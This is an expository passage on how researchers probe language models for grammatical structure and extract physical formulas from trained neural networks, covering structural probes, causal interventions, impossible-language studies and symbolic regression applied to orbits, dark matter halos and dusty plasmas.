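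Languages and language models also share a bias toward *information locality*, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. For example, English speakers say "big brown box" rather than "brown big box", which puts "box" next to "brown", the more predictable of the two adjectives. Futrell and Mahowald attribute the models' bias to the task of predicting the next token.

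### Training on altered text

To find out which of two rules a network tends to learn, researchers can train it only on sentences that fit both rules, then test it on sentences that fit only one. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) did this for subject-verb agreement in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*. Their artificial English included "my zebra by the yak swims", in which the verb agrees with both the main noun and the nearest noun. It left out sentences like "my zebras by the yak swim", which only the main-noun rule allows. A phrase could come between the subject and verb in this training text if its noun had the same number as the subject, although Futrell and Mahowald describe the two as always adjacent. After training on 50,000 sentences, small transformers chose the verb that agreed with the main noun in nearly all of the held-out sentences.

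The training objective made a large difference. In another task, networks turned statements into questions. The correct rule, which is based on phrases, turns "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", but a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" Again, the training examples fitted both rules. Networks trained to predict every word of the statement and the question chose the right verb about 75% of the time on average, though some runs were perfect and others much worse. Networks penalized only for errors in the question did less well. Across five tasks, predicting every word was the only objective that consistently led to the rule based on phrases.

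Ahuja and colleagues suggest that phrases are worth learning because they help predict many words at once, while a learner without phrases needs a separate rule for each dependency. They tested this by writing grammars for the agreement text and scoring each for simplicity and fit. Both scores are logarithms of probabilities, so scores closer to zero are better and the two can be added, much like the lengths of a rule and its exceptions.

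| Grammar | Simplicity + fit, 120 sentence types | Simplicity + fit, 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agrees with the main noun | −367 − 639 = −1,006 | −169 − 34 = −203 |
| Verb agrees with the nearest noun | −619 − 616 = −1,235 | −190 − 30 = −220 |
| Any kind of word may follow any other | −58 − 2,297 = −2,355 | −51 − 121 = −172 |
| List of all the sentence types | −4,567 − 574 = −5,141 | −281 − 30 = −311 |

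With 120 sentence types, the main-noun grammar scores best. It fits slightly less well than the nearest-noun grammar but needs only 38 rules, compared with 63. With 12 types, the text is so uniform that a grammar with almost no rules scores better than either. The transformers' behavior matched these scores. Those trained on 12 types showed no preference for the main noun over the nearest one, although they had seen as many sentences as those trained on 120. Two texts are not much evidence for a general law, but they suggest that researchers who want a network to learn phrases should vary the sentence patterns as well as add more text.

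A network can also contain both rules. Partway through training on questions, one network followed the phrase-based rule in only 30% of test sentences. Ahuja and colleagues switched off some of its *attention heads*, the components that bring in information from other tokens, and the remaining network followed the rule every time. When they switched off a different set instead, it never did. They could find both smaller networks for most of training, even as the full network came to follow the phrase-based rule more often. When they added 10,000 examples that fitted only the phrase-based rule, they could no longer find the other rule. Anyone who extracts a rule from part of a network therefore needs to check that the whole network follows it.

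### Impossible languages

Researchers have also altered text to create languages that no human community could speak. Chomsky and others had argued that language models cannot distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. Futrell and Mahowald report that Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training networks with the GPT-2 architecture on ordinary English and several altered versions. One version rearranged the words by a fixed but very complicated scheme, and another put an agreement marker exactly four tokens away from its verb. The networks learned ordinary English faster than the altered versions.

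Researchers have since disputed whether this holds beyond English. *Anything Goes?* (2025) made the comparison in languages from several families. The models showed some human-like biases, but they did not consistently learn the real languages more easily than the impossible ones. However, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports new training runs in which models again learned natural and impossible languages differently.

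Even where the difference is real, it may have little to do with grammar. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that networks learned several of the fixed rearrangements easily and struggled when the shuffling was random. Random shuffling leaves no word order to learn, so struggling with it is not evidence of a preference for human grammar. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls Kallini and colleagues' ranking of the altered languages arbitrary because it isn't based on a measure of how far each one departs from what is possible. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) also contests the approach and cites critics including Hunter (2025), who objects that Kallini and colleagues did not compare impossible languages with ones based on phrases.

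Futrell and Mahowald observe that many of the harder languages separate words that predict each other. A preference for keeping such words close together (information locality) could explain the slower learning without any preference for phrases. The agreement experiment is better evidence about phrases, because both candidate rules fitted the same text and only the network's bias could decide between them. It is also closer to what a linguist looking for new rules needs. A network that could learn impossible languages as quickly as natural ones would still be useful if, when trained on English, it generalised as English speakers do.

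### Whether hard problems have few solutions

Futrell and Mahowald also give a general argument for expecting networks to generalise as people do, which they take from the *contravariance principle* of Cao and Yamins (2021). If a problem makes many demands at once, few solutions will meet them all, so two systems that solve it will probably work in similar ways. Sorting a list of numbers makes few demands, and programmers have devised scores of methods for it. Vision makes many, since a visual system must be fast and must recognise objects in changing light. Networks trained to recognise objects do develop edge detectors like those in the visual cortex, and their later layers correspond to later stages of primate vision. Futrell and Mahowald argue that learning and using language also makes many demands, so we should expect transformers and brains to share part of their solution.

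The orbit experiments only partly support the principle. Following a single ellipse is fairly easy, and the problem has at least two good solutions. When Liu and colleagues made it more demanding by allowing the network only two positions, the network computed forces. Vafa's problem was more demanding in other ways, with up to ten planets, suns of different masses and two different time steps, but that network did not learn Newton's laws. Making a problem harder therefore leads to the structure a scientist wants only if the extra demands rule out the other solutions.

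People and language models face some of the same demands, such as storing a vocabulary and handling new sentences. But the models train on far more language than any child hears, as Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge. This may allow solutions that a child could not reach, just as a longer context allowed Liu's network to use ellipses. Even if language as a whole is difficult, small parts of it can have more than one solution. Ahuja's networks, for example, contained two ways of forming a question that worked equally well on the training text.

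## Testing a language model for grammar that linguists already describe

Ahuja and colleagues had to switch off parts of a network to find the two rules it contained. Linguists have two main ways to examine how a language model handles grammar internally. They can train a probe to read a grammatical property from the model's activations, or change the activations and see how the predictions change. Linguists can judge both methods most easily on grammar they have already described, because they know what the answer should look like.

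### Reading a tree from activations

A *dependency tree* links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "keys" depends on "are", "to" depends on "keys", and "cabinet" depends on "to". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Keys" is one link from the verb, while "cabinet" is three links away, although it is right next to the verb in the sentence. The verb agrees with "keys", the noun nearest to it in the tree.

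A network has no tree inside it, only a list of several hundred or a thousand numbers for each word. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether these lists contain a tree implicitly. They treated each list as a point in space. The ordinary distance between two such points reflects everything the network has recorded about the words, including their meaning, so they searched for a transformation of the space that keeps only what is relevant to the tree. Their *structural probe* is a matrix B that turns a word's activations h into a new list, in which every number is a weighted sum of the old ones:

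probe distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

In other words, subtract one word's activations from the other's, multiply by B, and add up the squares of the results. Hewitt and Manning fitted B to newspaper sentences that people had already parsed, making the following quantity as small as possible:

average over all pairs of words of |tree distance(i, j) − probe distance(i, j)|

The same B has to work for every sentence. Squared distances suit trees because of Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose each link is a step of length one, at right angles to all the others. If "are" is at (0, 0, 0), then "keys" is at (1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 0) and "cabinet" at (1, 1, 1). The squared distance from "are" to "cabinet" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of links between them.

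To rebuild the tree of a new sentence, the researchers computed the probe distance between every pair of words and took the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They scored each tree by its share of correct links, ignoring direction. They tested two early language models, ELMo and BERT, and compared them with baselines, some of which were very crude.

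| What the tree was built from | Correct links |
|---|---|
| No activations: each word linked to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word lists, without any context | 26.8% |
| The same lists, passed through a layer with random weights | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

Nearly half of all links join neighbouring words, so simply linking each word to the next would score almost 50%. The random layer has the same size and design as ELMo's first layer but no training, so the 17-point difference between them is a better measure of what ELMo had learned. BERT-large represents each word with 1,024 numbers, but letting B produce more than 64 or 128 brought no improvement, so the tree takes up only a small part of the representation.

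*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an informal account of the same work, applies the probe to agreement. The probe still placed a singular subject and its verb close together as more plural nouns came between them. It did so even when the verb was wrongly plural, so it was not just pairing the verb with a noun of the same number. The rest of the tree was less reliable, and some trees attached "the" to a verb. The account gives only a handful of examples rather than a systematic test.

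### Did the probe find the grammar or learn it?

A probe trains on thousands of labelled examples, so it might itself learn the grammatical task from activations that do little more than identify the words. For example, "cabinet" is always a noun, so a probe that can recognise the word can memorise its part of speech.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. To test a part-of-speech probe, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels. "Cabinet" might get label 12 and keep it wherever it occurs. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn this *control task* only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

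A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units reduced the accuracy only to 97.2% and raised the selectivity to 16.6.

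Selectivity can also change what researchers conclude about a model. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second layer (31.4) than in the first (26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from probes being able to identify individual words more easily there.

For dependency links, the control task randomly attached each word to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence, and kept the same choice wherever that word appeared. One neural probe was 92.3% accurate on real links and 93.0% on these arbitrary ones. The probe could therefore memorise a great deal, but this doesn't show that memorising explains its score on real links, since a word such as "keys" depends on different words in different sentences. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe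 recovered only 26.8% of real links when it received ELMo's word vectors without context, which identify each word, so it evidently cannot learn to parse from word identity alone.

Another way to meet the objection is to test a probe on examples quite unlike those it was trained on. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* for the difference between grammatical and probable, which raw probabilities had failed to capture in the comparison between snails and crustaceans. They took 50,000 sentences from ordinary text and damaged a copy of each by inserting stray tokens, deleting tokens or shuffling five consecutive tokens. They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the model's activations at the last token.

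Real grammatical errors rarely look like this, but the probe still separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in three English collections of linguists' examples better than the model's own probabilities did. It also worked in languages it was not trained on. The researchers measured the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the English-trained probe scored 0.83 in Swedish, 0.70 in Japanese and 0.65 in Russian, compared with 0.66, 0.59 and 0.47 for the model's probabilities.

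The probe was worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which is desirable in a measure of grammar. But with scores of 0.65 or 0.70, it still misclassifies many sentences, and the single number it gives each sentence doesn't show which rule a bad sentence has broken.

Even a perfect probe shows only that activations contain some information. The network might compute its next word without using it.

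### Replacing a singular with a plural

A *causal intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. After "The key to the cabinet", a language model should give "is" a higher probability than "are". To find out where it stores the number of the subject, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save its activations at "keys" in one layer.
2. Run the model on "The key to the cabinet", but in that layer replace the activations at "key" with the saved ones.
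3. Let the later layers compute as usual and record the new probabilities of "is" and "are".
4. Repeat this for other layers, other positions in the sentence and many other pairs of sentences.

A common measure of the effect comes from *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark for methods of this kind. If p is a probability before the replacement and p′ the same probability after it, then

effect = log [ p(is)/p(are) × p′(are)/p′(is) ]

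Suppose, using invented numbers, that "is" starts at 0.60 and "are" at 0.10, and that the replacement changes them to 0.10 and 0.50. The first ratio is 6 and the second is 5, so the effect is log 30, or about 3.4. If the replacement changes nothing, the two ratios cancel and the effect is zero.

A large effect at "key" in the first layer is expected, because replacing the activations there is almost the same as replacing the word. An effect at "cabinet" in a later layer is more informative. "Cabinet" is singular in both sentences, so if replacing its activations makes "are" more likely, the model must have carried the subject's number forward to the position where it predicts the verb.

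The activations at a word also hold much besides number. *Distributed alignment search* narrows the replacement to a single direction. Let b be the activations from the sentence being altered, s those from the other sentence, and a a direction of length one. The method changes b to

b + [(s − b) · a] a

If each word had only two numbers, b might be (2, 5) and s might be (−3, 9). If a is (1, 0), the result is (−3, 5), with the first number from s and the second from b. In practice, a can point in any direction. A training program adjusts a until the altered model predicts "are" for the singular sentence, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

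Because the direction comes from training, it raises a concern similar to the one about probes. Training may have found a direction that makes the model produce "are" regardless of the grammar. Researchers therefore need to test the direction on cases it was not trained for, and most of what they have learned from the method comes from these tests.

### Sentences with a gap

In "I know what she saw", the word "what" is the object of "saw", although English normally puts objects after the verb. Linguists call "what" the *filler*, the empty place after "saw" the *gap*, and the connection between them a *filler-gap dependency*. Because of the filler, the sentence can end at "saw", while "I know that she saw" still needs an object such as "him".

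English has many constructions with a gap, including direct questions ("Who did the man like?"), relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked"), clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") and topicalization ("The boy, the man liked"). Linguistic theories largely agree that these constructions have something in common. But each construction also has its own peculiarities, so a model might have learned them separately.

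Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether the Pythia models, a series of openly available language models, handle seven constructions separately or through a shared mechanism. They wrote templates for pairs such as "I know who the man liked", which can end with a full stop, and "I know that the man liked", which needs "him". They learned a direction in a model's activations from six constructions and applied it to the seventh, where it should have had no effect if the model handled each construction separately.

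They also applied it to two controls. One was subject-verb agreement over a similar distance. The other required the same choice between a full stop and "him", but the choice depended on whether the verb needs an object, as "liked" does and "ran" does not. This second control would show whether the direction merely favours full stops.

In single-clause sentences, the effect was significantly larger on constructions left out of training than on either control, at every position. The model had therefore learned something that these constructions share, though not a clean general rule. A direction learned from "who" sentences, which are about people, worked less well on "what" sentences, which are about things, even within the same construction. Standard accounts of English gaps make no such distinction. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that linguists might revise their theories in light of this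 and other effects, but they allow that the model may be only a noisy copy of what people do.

The sharing was also uneven. When the researchers trained on one construction at a time, directions from common constructions tended to transfer well to others, while rare constructions were affected more by directions learned from other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues propose that a model sees common constructions often enough to develop a mechanism for them, which it then reuses for rare ones. Two of the seven constructions don't fit this account well. Relative clauses are the most common, but their directions transferred poorly, and topicalization is rare, but directions from other constructions had little effect on it. The researchers point out that both are grammatically unlike most of the other constructions. This is a plausible explanation, but they added it after seeing the results,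 and seven constructions are too few to test it.

Directions learned from single-clause sentences also worked less consistently in sentences with two clauses. They worked at the start, lost much of their effect at the first verb, and recovered towards the last verb. If they had captured a rule that treats every clause alike, they should have worked throughout.

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) raised two objections to this approach. A learned direction may fit the particular words of its training sentences, and similar activations in two constructions may come from different parts of the network. They therefore replaced the activations of individual attention heads directly, without learning a direction. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, the same few heads in the middle layers carried information about the filler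 to the verb in the different filler-gap constructions. These results held when they changed the vocabulary, whereas results from distributed alignment search varied considerably.

Their study also found a case in which the mechanisms were not shared. "Any" and "ever" are acceptable after a word like "no", as in "No student has liked any", but not after "The student has liked". Questions, "if", "only" and superlatives also permit them, and some linguists have looked for a single condition behind all these contexts. The parts of the model that mattered, however, differed between contexts. The method therefore doesn't find a shared mechanism for every category linguists have named, which makes its positive result for gaps more convincing. Vocabulary may explain some of the contrast, since most of the gap constructions use a question word like "who", while "no", "if" and "fastest" have little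 in common.

Kumon and Yanaka also compared copies of the model saved during training. In a sample of English, indirect questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was …"). The effect for indirect questions approached its final strength by step 4,000 of 143,000, while the effect for pseudo-clefts was still weaker at step 10,000. The model ended up using the same mechanism for both. This fits the proposal that models learn common constructions first and rare ones follow.

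### From one language to another

*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) used structural probes and suggested that a model trained on several languages does not keep a separate grammar for each. In August 2026, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues tested this by intervention in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They learned a direction in one language and applied it in another.

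They used four models with between 1 billion and 3.4 billion weights, and fifteen languages. Their agreement sentences closely resemble the one about the keys. The English pair is "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", and there are similar pairs in eleven other languages. A second set of sentences, in thirteen languages, matched pronouns to names, as in "James lied because he" and "Mary lied because she". A third set, in seven languages, had gaps. The models were at least 90% accurate on 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and phenomenon, so they had a grammatical ability to investigate.

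Directions learned in one language also worked in other languages for all three phenomena. The effects were significantly larger than in two controls. One control applied the direction to an unrelated phenomenon, and the other measured the direction's effect on ungrammatical endings, such as "dog" and "give" in place of "is" and "are".

The direction might still have encoded only a translation between particular words, such as "are" and Italian "sono". To check this, the researchers replaced "is" and "are" with "has" and "have", and made similar changes in the other languages. The agreement directions still transferred significantly better than in the controls. The evidence for gaps was weaker with the new endings, and the difference from the control with ungrammatical endings was mostly not significant.

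Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. The researchers took a published measure of the syntactic distance between two languages and used it to predict the largest effect in any layer. An increase of one standard deviation in distance lowered that effect by 0.32 to 1.04 on the logarithmic scale above, depending on the phenomenon and the position in the sentence. Language family alone predicted transfer much less consistently.

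It is harder to show that grammar is the cause, because languages with similar syntax also tend to share tokens and related words, and Boguraev and colleagues found these measures too closely correlated to separate with their data. The choice of languages is also a problem, since all twelve in the agreement test and all seven in the test of gaps are Indo-European. Only the pronoun test included Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and choosing "she" after "Mary" depends at least as much on knowing names as on syntax. The study is good evidence that these models reuse mechanisms across related European languages, but weaker evidence that they do so across human languages in general.

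The frequency pattern from English did not carry over either. The team expected mechanisms to transfer from languages with more training text to the rest. Instead, in the one model whose training data they could examine, some languages were both strong sources and strong recipients of transfer, and these tended to be the most similar to the others. The correlation between this double role and similarity ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across the three phenomena, but each figure is based on only seven to thirteen languages, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

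### The wider record

These are only a few experiments from a large literature. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles published up to July 2025, with more than 3,000 individual results. It divides them into studies of what models output, studies that use probes, and "mechanistic" studies of how particular parts of a model work.

The coverage is very uneven. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles, and 91% of them include English. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together for 58%. Researchers have mostly studied parts of speech, agreement, word order and tree structure, which are easy to test with existing tools. They have done much less work on phenomena that involve meaning as well as form, such as negation, ellipsis and filler-gap dependencies.

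Within these limits, 85% of 147 studies with probes recovered the grammatical information they tested for, most often from the middle layers, and 79% of 140 mechanistic studies reported clear evidence of grammatical knowledge. These figures rely on each study's own conclusions, and researchers publish successes more readily than failures, so the true rates are probably lower. Graichen and colleagues still think the literature shows that transformers encode a good deal of syntax.

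Language models' accuracy on grammar tests varies with the construction and the language. On BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is ungrammatical, models average 72%, while guessing would score 50%. The median model scores over 85% on each kind of agreement but below 75% on words like "any" and on constraints on where gaps may occur. The best model equals or beats people in seven of the eleven categories listed. For other languages, Graichen and colleagues collected 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies and ranked each language by the amount of digital resources available for it. Accuracy was about seven percentage points higher for each step up that ranking.

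Probing studies, by contrast, succeed about as often on phenomena that models handle poorly as on those they handle well. If probes measured the knowledge that models use, they should succeed more often where models perform better. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further evidence that a successful probe does not reliably show how well a model represents grammar or whether it uses that representation. Yet only 19% of the studies intervene on a model. The reviewers had hoped to combine the mechanistic findings into an account of how transformers process syntax, but the studies differed too much in method and subject. Researchers agree much more on whether models contain grammatical information than on how models use it.

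### What the linguist has to supply

To train a structural probe, a researcher needs sentences with syntax trees, and linguists draw these trees in different ways. In "the keys to the cabinet", one scheme links "keys" to "to" and "to" to "cabinet". Another, Universal Dependencies, links "keys" directly to "cabinet" and attaches "to" to "cabinet". *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) compared these two kinds of scheme. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that probes on BERT and ELMo scored higher with Universal Dependencies in most languages.

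The models may be organised more like the second scheme, or its trees may be easier for this kind of probe to fit. Either way, the comparison only ranks two analyses that linguists had already written down. Like Chomsky's evaluation procedure, the probe can compare grammars but cannot produce one, so the scores would not show whether a third analysis described the model better.

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains a structural probe on ordinary dependency trees. It then uses the probe's distances to test a claim that is not represented in those trees but was already part of Chomsky's later theory.

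Interventions also depend on human choices, because someone has to decide which pairs of sentences to compare. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which has a dual, for exactly two, while English has only singular and plural. The dual might make a direction learned from English pairs work less well in Arabic. Researchers would see the weaker effect, but they could not tell from the experiment that the dual was the reason. They would have to suspect that first and write sentences that use the dual.

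## Extracting a formula or a decisive variable

An intervention on a language model can only test a distinction that somebody has already thought of. A few teams in physics and mathematics have gone further. They trained a network to predict something from a list of measurable quantities, then either replaced parts of the network with short formulas or worked out which quantities its predictions depended on. Several of these projects produced an exact statement that anyone can check without the network.

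### How symbolic regression works

Symbolic regression, which Vafa and colleagues used on their orbit network, builds its formulas out of variables, constants and operations such as multiplication. Many programs use a *genetic algorithm*, which imitates natural selection:

1. Generate a large number of random formulas.
2. Adjust the constants in each formula to fit the data, and measure the remaining error.
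3. Keep the formulas that are accurate for their length and discard most of the others.
4. Mutate some of the survivors by changing a part at random. For example, replacing r with r × r turns m₁m₂/r into m₁m₂/(r × r).
5. Recombine others by moving part of one formula into another. The top of m₁m₂/r and the bottom of m₂/(r × r) also make m₁m₂/(r × r).
6. Repeat from the second step for many generations, recording the most accurate formula of each length.

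Somebody still has to choose a length. Error alone is a bad guide, because a longer formula can always contain a shorter one and use its extra terms to fit noise. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, measured length by counting one point for each variable, constant and simple operation, and three for operations such as logarithms. They then picked the formula with the highest score:

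score = (log of the next shorter formula's error − log of this formula's error) / added length

The errors in this table are invented, for a force that really follows m₁m₂/r²:

| Formula | Length | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.80 | – |
| m₂/r | 3 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| m₁m₂/r | 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| m₁m₂/(r × r) | 7 | 0.020 | 1.50 |
| m₁m₂/(r × r) + 0.001 | 9 | 0.019 | 0.03 |

The last formula is the most accurate, but the fourth scores highest because the error drops sharply there. The score therefore suits a domain with one compact law. If a theory improves through many small additions, as the theory of the Moral Machine decisions did, no single length stands out.

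The search also takes far more computation as formulas get longer. Ten symbols can form ten million strings of length seven and 10²⁰ of length twenty. Cranmer and colleagues point out that a network can divide the problem. Suppose a relationship applies one function to the result of another, and finding each function takes a search through a billion candidates. Searching for both at once means trying 10¹⁸ combinations. If a trained network supplies the values that pass between the two functions, each can be searched for separately, for a total of only two billion candidates.

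### A network with separate parts for forces and motion

To get such intermediate values, Cranmer and colleagues used a *graph network*, which treats objects as points and their interactions as links between the points. They trained it on simulations of four or eight particles that attracted each other, carried electric charges or were joined by springs. It predicted each particle's acceleration in three steps:

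1. For every pair of particles, one small network takes their properties and positions and produces a list of numbers, called a *message*.
2. The program adds up all the messages that arrive at a particle.
3. Another small network turns this sum, together with the particle's own properties, into an acceleration.

Newton's mechanics has the same structure. A force acts between each pair of bodies, the forces on a body add up, and dividing the total by the body's mass gives its acceleration. But the messages need not be forces, and in the basic version each message had 100 components.

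Cranmer and colleagues argue that messages must be forces under certain conditions. Their argument ignores mass and assumes that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. When a particle has one neighbour, the last step converts a single message into a single force. When it has several, the same step must convert the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces. A conversion that preserves sums is linear, so it can only rotate the numbers, stretch them or mix them in fixed proportions. If a message also has exactly as many components as a force, the conversion can be reversed, and every message is a force in different coordinates.

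They tested this by restricting the messages. One version allowed only as many components as the space has dimensions. Another kept all 100 components but added their sizes to the training penalty, which pushes unneeded ones towards zero. The table gives the R² in two dimensions between the most variable message components and the true forces.

| Simulated force | 100 components | 2 components | 100 with a penalty |
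|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction that falls as 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

The unrestricted network predicted the springs almost as well as the others, with an error of 0.047 compared with 0.046 and 0.045, so no one could have told from its accuracy that its messages would be unreadable. It may still have computed forces, but spread them over many components that the comparison did not cover.

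The researchers then ran symbolic regression on one message component at a time. For the 1/r² attraction in three dimensions, it returned

message ≈ (0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) × m₂/r³

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles along two axes. Because Δx/r is the share of the force that points along the x axis, this is an inverse-square law in tilted coordinates. The receiving particle's mass is missing because it cancels out of that particle's own acceleration.

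The method sometimes failed, especially when the messages were not compact. In another design, the network added up energies, which are single numbers, so a message could not be spread across several numbers. With this design, the search recovered the potential energy in every simulation, including the one with electric charges.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues knew the laws of these simulations because they had written them. They next took a published simulation of the universe that contained 215,854 *halos*, clumps of dark matter whose gravity draws in ordinary matter. The task was to predict a halo's overdensity, meaning how much denser its surroundings are than average. As a baseline, they designed a formula by hand from the mass M of the halo and the total mass within 20 units of distance, each about three million light years:

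overdensity = C₁ + (C₂ + C₃M) × mass within 20 units

The penalized network's messages had only one informative component, and the search replaced the network with

overdensity = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M), where e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆dⱼ)^C₇)

Here Mⱼ is the mass of a neighbouring halo, dⱼ is its distance, and the C's are constants fitted to the data. The new formula gives nearer neighbours more weight, while the hand-made formula counts every neighbour within a fixed radius equally. The new formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for the hand-made formula and 0.421 for a constant guess. By the completeness measure, the hand-made formula was already about 90% complete relative to the new one. Some of the gain may come from flexibility, since the new formula has seven constants and the hand-made one has three.

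A further test makes flexibility a less likely explanation. The researchers hid the densest fifth of the halos, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula of the same form as before. The network's error rose from 0.0634 on the training halos to 0.142 on the hidden ones, while the formula's rose only from 0.0811 to 0.0892. The formula lost some detail that the network had captured, but it was much more reliable outside the range of the training data.

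When Cranmer and colleagues withheld the masses, the search produced a similar formula that used the relative speeds of halos instead. It was about as accurate as the hand-made formula, and speeds are easier to observe than masses. They could explain why nearby mass should matter most, but left the other differences from the hand-made formula for later work. Their results came from a single simulation, and they had not yet tested them on observations of the real universe.

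### Recovering Newton's law from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They trained a graph network to predict the accelerations of these 31 bodies, using 30 years of positions at half-hour intervals from a NASA database. They did not give the network the bodies' masses. Each body had one adjustable number, learned during training along with the weights, and the network divided the sum of the body's messages by this number.

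That division is Newton's second law. The researchers also built in his third law by making Earth's message to the Moon the exact opposite of the Moon's message to Earth. The network received only the distances between bodies, so its predictions could not depend on where the solar system is. Training on randomly rotated data taught it that direction does not matter either. It still had to learn how the force depends on the masses and the distance.

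Symbolic regression tried more than a hundred million formulas on 500 of the network's outputs. The formula with the best score was Newton's law of gravitation, with a good value for the gravitational constant. The law also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. When the researchers replaced the network's force calculation with the law and refitted the masses, the average error in the masses fell from about 9.1% to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly pull on any others in the data, such as Venus, which has no moon.

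Vafa's transformer had none of these assumptions built in, and the same kind of search failed to find Newton's law in it. Lemos and colleagues say that their result depended on the assumptions. Their data were also unusually clean, because NASA computes such positions by fitting the known equations of motion to telescope and spacecraft measurements.

Newton's law is also not the most accurate account of these orbits. *Machine Learning for Discovering Effective Interaction Kernels between Celestial Bodies from Ephemerides* (2021) reports a learned interaction that predicted trajectories better than Newton's law and came closer to the observed rate at which Mercury's orbit slowly turns. Einstein's theory of gravity explains the part of this turning that Newton's does not. Einstein's correction to Newton's law is far smaller than the errors of Lemos's network, so no search through that network's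 outputs could have found it.

### Forces in a dusty plasma

In these cases the researchers knew the answer or worked from a simulation. In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues studied a real system that physicists understand only roughly.

A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with small particles floating in it. The team put between 9 and 18 plastic beads, each about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, into argon plasma and tracked them in three dimensions. The beads are negatively charged and repel each other. But ions also stream downwards past each bead and leave a positively charged wake beneath it. This wake can attract a lower bead, while the lower bead still repels the upper one. The forces between the beads are therefore not equal and opposite, or *non-reciprocal*, and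 a network with Newton's third law built in would have modelled them incorrectly.

The researchers trained three networks together, one for each kind of force, so that the total matched each bead's measured horizontal acceleration:

- The interaction network received the horizontal distance between two beads, their heights, and a stand-in for each bead's size.
- The environment network received a single bead's position and size, to account for the electric fields and the flow of ions.
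- The drag network received only the size.

The team used a bead's average height as a stand-in for its size, because heavier beads float lower. They needed more than a year of weekly meetings to arrive at this fairly simple design, according to Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025).

On data held out of training, the total force matched the acceleration with an R² above 0.99 in all five experiments. This figure applies only to the total, although the university's announcement quotes a team member as saying that they can describe the non-reciprocal forces with more than 99% accuracy. Yu and colleagues point out that three wrong forces could add up to the right total, so as a check they estimated each bead's mass in two ways. The first estimate used drag, which depends on a bead's width, and the width gives the mass if the density is known. The second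 used the fact that two beads at the same height should push each other equally hard, so the ratio of their accelerations gives the ratio of their masses. They set the scale of the second estimate using the manufacturer's figure for the largest beads, and the two estimates agreed closely.

They did not use symbolic regression. Instead, they took a formula that physicists already used for beads at the same height and fitted it to the interaction network's output:

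force = (A/ρ) × (1/ρ + 1/λ) × e^(−ρ/λ)

Here ρ is the distance between the beads, A depends on their charges, and λ is the *screening length*, which determines how quickly the plasma weakens the force. The fitted values contradicted two common assumptions.

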